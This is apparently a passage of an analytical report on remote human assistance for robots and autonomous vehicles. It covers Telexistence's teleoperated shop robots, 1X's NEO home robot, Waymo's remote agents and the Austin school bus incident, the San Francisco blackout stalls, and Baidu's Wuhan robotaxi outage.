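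The business doesn't seem to depend on low pay. Sixty workers at $315 a month cost $18,900, or $63 for each of 300 shops, so doubling their wages would add $63 per shop each month. Office space, headsets and managers cost extra, but those costs would not double. One commenter in Master Blaster's article, who claimed to own two FamilyMart franchises, thought installation costs 1.2 million yen and said most shops clear less than 100,000 yen a month. If that is anywhere near right, shop owners have more reason to worry about the price of the machine than about the operators' wages. Much of the saving comes from sharing one worker among many shops, and that would remain if the worker earned more.

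The work is also physically unpleasant. A worker who makes 50 rescues in eight hours puts the headset on about every ten minutes. Rowel Atienza, who teaches machine learning at the University of the Philippines, compared the effect to teleportation and warned that people who suddenly lose sight of their surroundings can become exhausted and have accidents.

Each time a worker rights a can, Telexistence records the movements and uses them to train the model that controls its robots. In June 2025 it announced that it was also passing such data to Physical Intelligence, an AI company in San Francisco, with the aim of making these tasks fully autonomous, which would remove the need for the workers. Lionel Robert, a professor of robotics at the University of Michigan, said workers were going from losing a job to a machine to "becoming the watcher of the machine".

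Whether the operators also lose their jobs depends on how often each robot needs rescuing and how many robots there are. Rescues per robot should fall as the model improves, but the number of robots is about to rise. Today there is one operator for every five shops. At that ratio, FamilyMart would need 3,200 operators if all of its roughly 16,000 shops in Japan took a robot. If the robots needed only a tenth as much help, the company would still need 320, over five times the present staff. Full automation would end the job, and AI is advancing quickly, but similar forecasts have been wrong before. The Brookings Institution estimated that 86% of customer service tasks were highly automatable, yet Fortune found that employment in such work was still rising in 2026. Robert also expects a mixture of people and machines to last.

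The critics have a stronger case about who benefits. A worker is paid once for a shift, but Telexistence and its partner can keep using the recorded movements for as long as they are useful.

### A home robot with an expert by appointment

1X's robot, NEO, has legs, two arms and a soft covering. It is about 1.68 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. 1X began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. 1X's *NEO* promises "basic autonomy" at delivery. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Consumer Humanoid Home Robot* lists the robot's first abilities as opening doors, fetching things and switching lights on and off.

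For harder chores, such as laundry, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an *expert*. At the agreed time, the expert connects to the robot and guides it through the chore. Recordings of the session help train NEO to do the chore alone.

Here the owner makes the request, unlike in the escalations described so far, so NEO doesn't have to recognise that it can't fold shirts. Appointments also remove much of the queueing problem, because 1X can schedule an expert's work in advance. But an appointment two days away doesn't help when NEO has just dropped a jar of honey.

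The Wall Street Journal tried 1X's NEO robot in October 2025. It found the robot slow and prone to mistakes and saw it do nothing autonomously, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. If a person was controlling everything the newspaper saw, the slowness and mistakes must have come from the robot's body, the controls or the operator's skill rather than from weak AI, and better autonomy software would not necessarily fix them.

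In July 2026, 1X released a video of new hands with 25 joints and a sense of touch fine enough to pick grapes. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, cites a finding by WIRED magazine that engineers had programmed some of the movements in the video beforehand or controlled them live. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, found the hardware impressive but short of the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. 1X has also announced a new AI model and claims that NEO can now generate and carry out actions in "countless scenarios".

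NEO's progress by late 2026 is hard to establish. 1X planned its first American deliveries for 2026, and OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* gives December as the target. On 9 October, Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)* still listed the robot as available for pre-order. Two weeks later, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) said in its headline that humanoids had finally reached people's flats, with the "awkward" detail that an operator in a headset runs them. Neither account shows that NEO was working in a paying customer's home. OODA Loop also reports that 1X had not specified which functions would work without a person, and the company has published no intervention rate to compare with Telexistence's.

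The $499 monthly rent puts a rough limit on how much the experts, who work in the United States, can do. At an assumed cost of $20 an hour, which is low, the entire rent would pay for 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. With two one-hour sessions a week in each home, one full-time expert could serve up to 20 homes, and the rent might cover the costs. A family that wanted the dishes, laundry and floors done every day by remote control would cost 1X more than it paid. By comparison, an operator in Manila, at $315 a month, costs less than $2 an hour.

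### Strangers' eyes and hands in the home

A remote expert using NEO to fold laundry has to see the laundry and everything around it. A fixed security camera shows only the view its owner chose, whereas NEO's cameras move with the robot, which can also open cupboards. Early buyers must agree to remote training, so they can choose when an expert looks into their home but cannot refuse altogether.

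1X responds with three controls, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot*. The owner has to authorise each session, the software blurs people in the expert's view, and the owner can mark no-go zones for the robot. The company also speaks of a "social contract" in which customers provide data from their homes in exchange for a more capable robot.

The controls answer part of the objection. Asking permission prevents an expert from connecting unannounced, and a no-go zone around a bedroom is easy to understand. Blurring protects less, because it hides faces and bodies but not the letters on the table or the medicine by the sink. Only one person signs the contract, so a cleaner, a visiting friend or a teenage child may never have agreed to its terms. People do let human cleaners into their homes, often with a key, and some may prefer a blurred view from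 an office to a stranger in the kitchen, but a cleaner doesn't leave with a recording of the home.

All three controls protect the family from an honest operator who follows the rules. They may do much less against an intruder, because whoever controls the software may be able to switch them off. One man remotely accessed thousands of DJI's Romo robot vacuums because their security was so poor, according to a 2026 article by Hollister listed in Gwern's *‘robotics’ directory*. A hijacked vacuum can do little besides film the home, but NEO can lift 70 kilograms, by its maker's figures. One of the first commands that 1X advertises is "Get the door", so a burglar who took control of NEO could use it to open the door from inside.

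Authorised sessions also carry a physical risk if the connection drops. A caged parcel arm that loses its operator can stop where it is, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing. If its motors cut out, it falls, perhaps onto a child or down the stairs. NEO's low weight and soft body should make a fall less harmful, but it had trouble balancing in early demonstrations. Its software must also bring the expert's unfinished task to a safe stop, even though the owner booked the expert because NEO could not do the job alone. If the home's Wi-Fi fails while an expert is using NEO to carry a pan of hot soup, for example, the robot has to stay upright and put the pan down safely by itself.

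## Waymo cars that send questions to remote staff

In ordinary service, remote staff at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, only answer a car's questions or suggest a route, and the car drives itself. 1X's experts, by contrast, move NEO's arms. In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week in six American cities.

### What the car asks and what the agent can do

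The car starts every exchange with a remote agent. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks where traffic cones stand in an odd pattern, and the car sends an agent a question about which lane they close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The agent can then mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

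The car checks a suggested path against its own sensor readings before it moves. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it, and sets off once the road is clear.

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), software matches each request from a car with a free agent certified for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. The agent answers in "a matter of seconds" on average, then returns to a shared pool. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car finds the solution before the agent replies.

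Nobody watches the car between requests for help, so a remote agent can't catch a failure that doesn't trigger a request. If the agent's advice doesn't get a stopped car moving, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive it away.

### The Event Response Team

Waymo gives the hardest jobs to a separate group of senior agents, the Event Response Team, all of whom work in the United States. They deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require.

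On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old ran into the road from between two vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

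The team also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. In a February 2026 letter, Waymo told Markey that it had used the tool only in training and that no human can start driving its cars remotely. The second claim is true of normal driving but a little hard to reconcile with a tool that lets someone choose when a stopped car moves forward.

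Sometimes a person at the scene can solve the problem fastest. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how an officer climbed into a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting, switched off its driving system with remote help from Waymo, and drove it into a car park. Waymo says this took less than three minutes.

### Why 43 cars per agent does not reveal the intervention rate

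Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only staffing figure the company has published. About 70 agents, including the Event Response Team, are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines.

In a passage that Human Progress reprints, the newsletter Understanding AI called 70 agents a "surprisingly small number" and a clue to how often the cars need help. The clue is weak because the ratio of cars to agents counts every car Waymo owns, including those parked or charging. The cars drive a combined four million miles or so a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour. If they average 20 mph, which is a guess, about 1,200 of them are moving at any moment, or 17 for each agent.

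The 70 agents could attend to at most 6% of the moving cars at once, so people cannot be secretly driving them all. But the published figures barely constrain the intervention rate, r. In the utilisation formula, N × r × s / m, Waymo has published the number of cars (N) and the number of agents (m), but not the time each answer takes (s) or the share of the shift that agents spend answering (the utilisation). Plausible guesses for those two give very different rates.

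| Share of time agents are busy | Time per answer | Answers per hour, whole fleet | Answers per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 minutes | 420 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 30 seconds | 4,200 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 10 seconds | 17,640 | 7.4 |

The table's last rate is 42 times its first, and all three rates are consistent with 70 agents. Waymo says that a typical exchange lasts only seconds, which suggests a higher rate, but some agents spend much longer on crashes, and others may have little to do overnight. The table also leaves out requests that the car withdraws before anyone answers. If those are the vast majority, the cars send several times as many requests as the agents answer. The table also doesn't account for correlated requests, such as those during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

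The fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October 2026, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would now cover about 60 cars, but the company has not published a newer count of agents. A fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 465 agents on duty at the February ratio. Waymo expects to need fewer because, it says, software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile.

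### Seven companies that would not give a number

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often their vehicles call for help and in what proportion of cases the human's input changes what the vehicle does. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which his office published at the end of March, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles call for help.

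Their reasons varied. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility wrote that companies measure requests differently, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". Motional instead volunteered that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Those percentages describe only the mix of requests, so the total could have gone up or down.

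May Mobility's concern about comparability is reasonable. One company might count every request its cars send and another only those that an agent answers, and for Waymo the two totals would be far apart. Ranking companies by raw rates could even do harm, because a company that wanted to look good could make its cars send fewer requests, and some of the missing requests would have been necessary. But Markey partly avoided this problem by asking separately about requests that changed the car's plan and those that didn't. The companies could also have stated their definitions, or given the numbers to a regulator in confidence.

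The better reason to want to know how often cars send requests is that any answer could be wrong. If agents gave one wrong answer in 10,000, the three rates in the table would produce about one, ten or 42 wrong answers a day. Most of those might be harmless, but nobody outside Waymo can estimate how many there are. The senator's office gives a weaker reason, arguing that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, but a car can send frequent requests and still be Level 4.

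The companies were more forthcoming about what happens when remote staff give a wrong answer. The senator's office reports that all seven gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla's published letter describes a "safety envelope" that limits speed and checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before the car accepts a command, but it doesn't say outright that the car rejects bad advice. Tesla is also the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

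The investigation also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad, and the only one where a large share of remote staff lack an American driving licence. Waymo replied that its agents in the Philippines must hold a local licence and a clean driving record, and that it trains them on American road rules. Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the whole practice. His office's only evidence that the assurances about bad advice might be wrong came from an agent in Michigan.

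### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin wrongly passed a school bus that had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central barrier, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop.

The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB, which has video of the event. Three cars then overtook the bus in the next westbound lane. A fourth passed the Waymo car on its right while it waited for the agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles broke the law, five of them with human drivers.

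The agent's check could only have made this stop worse. A "Yes" would have kept the car where it was, but the agent answered "No", which let it go. The question is useful when the car has stopped for a parked bus that nobody is boarding, since the car would otherwise block the lane until the bus left. Waymo can't get that benefit without the risk of wrongly releasing a car, because the car asks when it can't tell the two cases apart.

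Suppose cars ask remote agents 1,000 times whether a bus is loading children, 900 of the buses are, and the agents are wrong 1% of the time. The agents would free 99 of the 100 cars that had stopped unnecessarily, but would also send nine cars past a bus with children around it. Whether this result is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A car that waits an extra minute annoys the drivers behind it, while a car that goes too soon may hit a child.

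A safer design would make "No" harder to give than "Yes". The car could wait for a second agent to confirm a "No" before it moved. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. In practice the gain would be smaller, since two people looking at the same poor picture are likely to make the same mistake. The question could also be clearer. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, so a "No" could be an answer to either part.

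The car's ability to reject bad advice offers little protection here. It can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about whether a bus's signals are on, because it asked when it was unsure of its own reading. Its collision avoidance was presumably still working as it passed the bus, so it might well have braked for a child in the road, but the law makes drivers stop because children can appear from behind a bus with very little warning. Eleven days later in Santa Monica, a Waymo car with working collision avoidance braked for a child who ran out from between two vehicles, but still hit her.

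In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, as Philip Koopman recounts in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported.

It is still unclear why the agent in Michigan answered "No". The NTSB published its preliminary account in March 2026, but it is still investigating the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture. An agent based in Michigan probably had an American licence, and moving all the Philippine jobs to the United States would not have prevented this error. It is also possible that the flashing lights were hard to see on the video, or that four cars driving past made the bus look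 inactive. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers, but there is no evidence yet that it did so here.

### A recall with a different cause

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for months because of a software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, traces the fault to an August 2025 release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on to clear the road. The car did not send a question to remote staff because the software registered no uncertainty about what to do.

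Waymo installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It said the new software handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers do. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced the fix, and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

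The January event came after this correction, and the car stopped, as the new software was designed to make it do. A company can correct a software fault in every car within two weeks, but this correction did not protect against the agent's mistake.

In November 2026 the regulator reopened the matter with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, so it may also show how many followed a wrong answer from an agent, though the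 public record so far describes only one such incident in detail.

### Is advice a form of control?

Waymo says its staff give "advice, not control". According to the company, the car makes every real-time driving decision, and agents do not watch it or play any part in avoiding collisions. A Waymo executive told the Senate that an agent's reply is "just one additional input", according to Futurism. In 2025 the German testing firm TÜV SÜD audited one of Waymo's remote centres over several days and confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance.

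Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for decades, thinks what matters is whether the remote person's decision can hurt somebody, not whether that person has a steering wheel. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he argues that asking is pointless unless the answer can change what the car does, and that a person whose answer does change it has affected safety and owes the public reasonable care.

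He proposes replacing "driver or assistant" with six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. The Waymo examples in this table apply his scheme to the company's own description of its work.

| Role | What the person does | Nearest example at Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the motion, such as steering | None remotely; the 2 mph prompt comes closest |
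| Supervisor | Watches the whole time and steps in without being asked | None remotely |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan when the system asks | The agent who answered "No" in Austin |
| Responder | Deals with an open-ended problem after something has gone wrong | The Event Response Team |
| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take one of the other roles | Agents waiting in the pool |
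| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, checks and repairs the vehicle | Depot staff |

A supervisor monitors a car continuously, while a decider provides remote assistance. A decider answers questions like "is that light red?", and a responder answers questions like "what do I do now?" By this definition, an agent who works out a path for a stuck car is a responder, even though Waymo treats such proposals as ordinary remote assistance. One agent could switch between decider and responder within a minute, and might need different training for each role.

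Waymo correctly says that its agents do not drive, at least as the industry standard defines driving, but Koopman is right that they still have responsibility for safety. A road worker who waves a motorist into oncoming traffic isn't driving the car either, but most people would still blame the worker, along with the motorist if the danger was easy to see. Koopman adds that recognising a traffic light or a school bus is part of the driving task, so a car that sends a question about one is handing a small part of that task to a person.

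Waymo's own practices suggest that its remote agents affect safety. It tests 45% of them for drugs and alcohol every three months, and suspends an agent's certificate after a mistake until the agent has retrained. It told Markey that a car may ask for advice even when it could confidently proceed, and called this "a helpful safety redundancy". However, wrong advice can make the car less safe.

Whether the law treats the remote worker as the vehicle's operator also affects who pays after a crash. In an interview for Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, a specialist named Gallun explains that if the worker counts as the operator, a victim can bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the worker's employer may be liable too. If the computer is the only driver, the victim may have to prove that the product was defective, which is the kind of case companies prefer. Koopman objects that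 an injured pedestrian shouldn't have to work out whether a person or a program made the decisive mistake.

But he doesn't want the agent to take all the blame. An agent who has just joined a situation knows less about it than somebody in the car, and a company could find it convenient to blame a call-centre worker for a badly designed system. He would prefer a rule that makes the manufacturer responsible for whatever the car does while its computer is driving, even when the computer follows bad advice. Under that rule, Waymo would have been responsible for what its car did in Austin, no matter who typed the "No", and would have had a good reason to make its cars ask twice.

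## Two robotaxi fleets that stopped at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

When remote agents cannot keep up with requests for help, cars can stop all over a city, which affects far more cars than a wrong answer that sends one past a school bus. Waymo's agents fell behind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco led many of its cars to request help on the same evening. Three months later, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The two events looked alike to bystanders, but extra remote staff would probably have helped only in San Francisco.

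### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. The cars mostly managed this, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

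Sometimes, though, a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it should cross. Waymo had introduced this check in its early days of driverless service and kept it because it worked in smaller power cuts. Without the check, a car that mistook a hidden red light for a dead signal could drive into cross traffic. But the car stayed where it was until an agent dealt with the request, so it depended on a quick reply.

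For the first five hours this caused no notable trouble, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above normal, the agents fell behind, and some cars waited at dark junctions. The sun set at about the same time, which may have made dead signals harder to recognise, but Waymo has not explained the timing. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

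Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, so the average car stopped about twice. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports more than 1,500 robotaxis, counting stops as cars. The stops include some ordinary delays, such as a congested merge. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times, a Waymo spokesperson told KQED.

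Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, though their length matters more than their number. A car that blocks a junction for two minutes is a nuisance, but some cars blocked emergency vehicles for much longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes an ambulance dispatched at 5.14 pm that met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue while firefighters were trying to reach a fire nearby. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire truck there at 5.46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

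Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline.

Waymo had some warning of this. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

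### Why the requests piled up

A large fleet normally makes staffing easier. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 5% chance of needing an agent at any given moment, regardless of what the other cars are doing. On average 40 cars need one, and the number rarely goes above 60, so 60 agents are nearly always enough. If a blackout raises the chance to 50% for every car, about 400 need an agent at the same time. These requests are correlated, and a company that staffed for the average would be short by hundreds of agents.

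A simple queue shows how long the cars might wait. The only figure here that comes from Waymo is the 70 agents on duty worldwide, which it published two months after the blackout. All the others are assumptions:

- Each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can clear 140 a minute.
- Waymo's other cities use 50 of those, which leaves 90 a minute for San Francisco.
- 800 cars are driving among the dark signals, and each drives for four minutes between receiving one answer and sending its next request.

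If no car had to wait, each would send a request every four and a half minutes, and the 800 cars together would send about 178 a minute. That is about twice the 90 a minute that the agents can clear, so a queue forms. A stopped car sends no further requests, so the queue levels off when the cars still moving send 90 requests a minute.

At that point, 800 cars share 90 answers a minute, so each car gets one answer every 800/90 = 8.9 minutes. It spends four of those minutes driving and half a minute being served, and waits for the rest:

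mean wait = 800/90 − 4 − 0.5 = 4.4 minutes

In general, the mean wait is N/c − d − s, where N is the number of affected cars, c is the number of their requests the agents can clear each minute, d is the driving time between requests, and s is the time an answer takes. The formula works only while the agents are fully busy. A negative result means the agents can keep up with the requests.

The 8.9 minutes depends only on the number of cars and the agents' capacity, so each extra minute that a car can drive without help takes a full minute off its wait. If the cars sent requests half as often, every eight minutes, the mean wait would fall by over 90%, to 800/90 − 8 − 0.5 = 0.4 minutes.

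| Change | Answers per minute for San Francisco | Mean wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4.4 minutes | 395 |
| 10 more agents | 110 | 2.8 minutes | 305 |
| 37 more agents | 164 | 0.4 minutes | 62 |
| Cars send requests half as often | 90 | 0.4 minutes | 35 |

Waymo would have needed about 37 more agents to match the software change by hiring, more than half the number it has on duty worldwide. It would have had to find them on the last Saturday before Christmas, whereas it can send new instructions to every car at once. If each answer took 15 seconds, the 70 agents could also keep up with every request in this example.

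Both of those remedies can reduce safety. An agent with 15 seconds to judge a dark junction may make more mistakes, and a car that sends fewer requests loses some of the checks that Waymo thought worth having. The check probably adds little for a dark signal in the middle of a known blackout, but skipping it would be much riskier around school buses.

The example is almost certainly worse than what happened that evening. It would produce about 5,000 stops, averaging nearly five minutes each, in the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. That is three times as many long stops as Waymo recorded in eleven hours. Either fewer than 800 cars must have been among the dark signals at once, or they must have sent requests less often than in the example.

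The example also leaves out how stopped cars can lengthen the queue. They block traffic, and the jam can create new problems for other cars to send to the agents. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer strictly in order of arrival, they may spend their time on cars that cannot move until the one in front does. Smith has seen other companies in the industry sort and assign requests poorly, and thinks this can cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He was speculating about Waymo's case, but the company later told the city hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, according to a summary by the county transport authority, SFCTA.

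### Should a car wait in the lane?

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", apparently not a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble.

The timeline largely supports him. The cars followed a rule that Waymo had written for a small fleet and had not revised as the fleet grew. Waymo began returning some cars to their depot at about 3 pm, because its own buildings had lost power, but kept offering rides for almost three more hours. A suspension at 5 pm might have come too late for the ambulance, since cars take time to clear the streets. Of the 42 incidents reported to the city that afternoon and evening, the largest number came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A suspension at 3 pm would have had a much better chance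 of clearing the streets in time for the ambulance.

But a shortage of agents can't explain every blocked road. At 2.20 pm, more than two hours before the surge in requests, firefighters reached the burning substation and had to move a Waymo car out of the way themselves.

Smith criticizes the design of the car. He doesn't accept that a car has reached an adequate minimal risk condition if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. At a dark traffic signal, a human driver waits for a turn and goes. A car that sits there for five minutes because no remote operator has answered fails Smith's test, even if it would have crossed safely once an operator said yes.

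Waymo could point out that the standard as written accepts a stop in the lane. It could also argue that a car waiting for an answer hasn't given up its trip, and so doesn't need to reach a minimal risk condition yet. The second defence is too broad, because it would let a car block a lane for an hour while its trip was officially still in progress. Pulling over can also be impractical, since the kerb in San Francisco is often full of parked cars and there may be nowhere better to wait.

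A time limit would deal with much of the problem. After a minute without an answer, the car could look for a gap at the kerb or a quiet side street, and leave the junction if it found one. Koopman and Smith can both be right. Waymo ran out of agents because it planned badly, and the shortage affected ambulances because its cars waited in the road. If the cars had been able to wait somewhere harmless, the shortage would mainly have made passengers late.

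### A lost connection in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began to receive reports of stationary robotaxis at 8.57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a video in which a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

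Only some passengers could reach remote staff. A passenger named Lu was in a car that stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. The system automatically hung up his calls from the rear-seat screen, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He called the customer service line more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". His journey should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

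FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes another passenger who had a much easier time. The passenger read on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, and pressed the SOS button when nobody had come after ten. Somebody answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, and offered a refund. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away. Lu's doors would have opened too, but he judged the traffic too dangerous to get out.

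The police called the cause a suspected "system failure", which is too vague to show what failed. More specific evidence suggests that the problem was the connection between the cars and Baidu's computers. Financial News (2026) reports that an officer at the scene said about 100 robotaxis had lost their signal at the same time. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communications breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. Lu told Wang that his car pulled off the main carriageway after the SOS system finally responded. If so, at least one car could still drive once it was back in contact.

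iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states outright that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered a programmed stop on the spot, but names no source. On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings and the company's corrections. By early September Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor what it had changed, according to FintecDaily.

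In San Francisco, each extra agent could have answered two more requests a minute, and nearly all the cars eventually moved off. In Wuhan, if the connection did fail, more agents would have made no difference, because a car that has lost its connection can't send a request. The company has to send people out to it. If Baidu had ten crews in the city and each needed 20 minutes per car, they would take more than three hours to clear 100 cars.

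An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended the stop as a deliberate safety measure and compared it to what Waymo's cars did in the blackout. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Stopping is better than driving on with a broken computer. But if only the connection had failed, each car still had its sensors, brakes and driving software, so by Smith's distinction a stop in a fast lane would count as a failure of the driving system.

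Similarly, the final draft of a Chinese standard, completed on 16 June 2026, would require an automated driving system to handle the situation with its own on-board software when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. That would cover an overloaded team of agents as well as a lost connection, so cars that met the standard would probably have coped better in San Francisco too.

### China's freeze on new permits

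Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles in April, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). No company could add robotaxis to its fleet, start a new test project or enter a new city. Existing services run by Baidu's rivals continued, but Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped altogether. Three government agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their safety and improve their monitoring.

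The industry review ended in late June, and by late July some cities were gradually issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers, and by early August people could order rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes the restart as confined to outlying areas with simpler traffic, and in one of them users waited a long time without getting a car.

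The freeze gave the whole industry a reason to check its backup arrangements, which a penalty for Baidu alone would not have done. But other companies can't easily tell whether they have the same fault, because neither Baidu nor the government has explained it.

### What Waymo changed, and how it fared

Waymo made two changes specifically for blackouts. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can react sooner than they did in December. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the San Francisco hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dead signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

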